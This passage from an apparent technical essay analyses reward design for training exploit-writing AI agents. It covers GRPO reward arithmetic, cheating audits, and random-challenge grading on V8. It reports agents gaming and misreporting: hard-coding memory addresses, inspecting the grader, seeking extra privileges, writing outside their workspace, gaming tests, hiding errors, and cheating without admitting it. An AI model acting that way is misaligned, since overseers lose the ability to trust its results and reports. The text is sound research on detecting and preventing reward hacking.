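If nobody in the group succeeds honestly, setting the cheating rollout's reward to zero makes all eight rewards equal. The group then provides no signal, so nothing discourages the shortcut. A reward of −1 for confirmed cheating would give that rollout an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38, so the model would learn to avoid the shortcut even on a target it can't solve. However, wrongly flagging an unusual but valid exploit as cheating would strongly discourage it.

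Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training. That rate is low for tasks the model often solves, but the effect on training depends on how many cases the audit missed. If the audit confirmed cheating in 2% of rollouts and caught 90% of all cases, another 0.22% of rollouts would contain undetected cheating and keep their rewards.

| Honest success rate | Share of rewards that go to undetected cheating |
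|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 69% |

*MiMo-V2.6* doesn't say what share of cases its audits caught, and the 90% is only an illustration. Security made up 4% of the training tasks, and the paper describes zeroing rewards for coding tasks, so the low rate is weak evidence of how well these measures would work on exploits.

Auditing an agent for cheating is also harder when the task is to write an exploit. In NIST's guidance on CAISI's method, reviewing records was more reliable when the reviewing system knew the intended solution, but a flaw that nobody has exploited has no intended solution. Reading the agent's reasoning may not reveal the cheating either. The agents in Xiaomi's examples wrote down what they were about to do, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

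Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reduced reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests in games, simulated robots and custom environments. They found the trade-offs harder in practice, partly because detectors raise false alarms and agents adapt to the detectors.

### Random challenges

EXPLOITBENCH gives credit when the agent demonstrates a capability under conditions it can't know in advance, not when the submission's output merely claims success. To test whether a submission can read memory inside V8's sandbox, the grader puts a fresh random number in memory, provides its location and checks whether the submission returns the number. To test whether it can write memory, the grader chooses a value and checks whether the submission wrote it to the right place.

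A submission has to pass three rounds, and the random values and memory layout change in each one. The sandbox check uses a 32-bit random number, so a guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right in one round, and about one in 8 × 10²⁸ of being right in all three. To pass the test for running code, the agent's code also has to use a fresh random value, by making a change that contains it and that ordinary JavaScript in V8 can't make.

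Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs with a program that looked for suspicious behaviour. It flagged 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which might have been right once but would be wrong after the memory layout changed. In another 19 cases, agents tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges, and in two, they tried to write files outside their workspace. None of this earned credit.

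Not all of these cases were attempts to cheat. A person developing an exploit might hard-code an address while testing an idea, and some of the attempts to gain privileges were apparently meant to install software. Random challenges are useful partly because grading doesn't require judging the agent's intentions. A hard-coded address earns no credit, whether the agent meant to deceive the grader or misunderstood the task.

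Passing a random challenge shows that the agent has a capability but not which flaw provided it, so a trainer who cares about the flaw needs another check. The checks are also specific to V8, and another program would need its own. Lee and Brumley also had to close two ways to cheat the grader that worked, or could have worked, in early prototypes.

### One reward or several

Each partial reward needs its own check, and each check may have a gap that an agent could exploit. If every check independently had a 5% chance of such a gap, the chance of at least one would be 5% for a single final check, 34% for eight milestones and 56% for 16.

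Shrinking the partial rewards doesn't help much on hard targets, because under GRPO a rollout that earns even a tiny bonus gets the full +2.65 advantage if the other seven in its group earn nothing. The size of the bonus matters only when another rollout earns more.

A single pass-or-fail reward has fewer checks to get wrong, but an agent that exploits a gap in the only check earns the full reward. The agents that looked up published fixes and the models that gamed deliberately wrong tests both did so to pass tests. Pass-or-fail rewards can also encourage less obvious gaming. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that models trained without the comparative grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and changed settings to suit the evaluation.

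For some coding tasks that the model often solved, Xiaomi's researchers multiplied the test result by two quality scores:

$$R=R_{\text{test}}\times S_{\text{solution}}\times S_{\text{behaviour}}$$

*R*_test is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, so an agent gets no reward for quality unless the tests pass. The drawback is that every failed attempt gets the same zero. Potential-based shaping has a similar limitation under GRPO, because taking back the credit at the end leaves failed rollouts with equal scores.

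When every rollout in a group fails, a reward provides a signal only if it scores some failures higher than others. An agent can therefore always earn such a reward without finishing the task, but the trainer can choose what the agent has to do to earn it. A reward for passing a random memory challenge, unlike one for running commands, requires the agent to demonstrate a primitive that an exploit may need.

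An agent could still learn to build the primitive and stop there. The trainer could remove the partial credit once full exploits are common enough for the agent to learn from them alone, since by then the partial credit would encourage stopping early more than it would help training.
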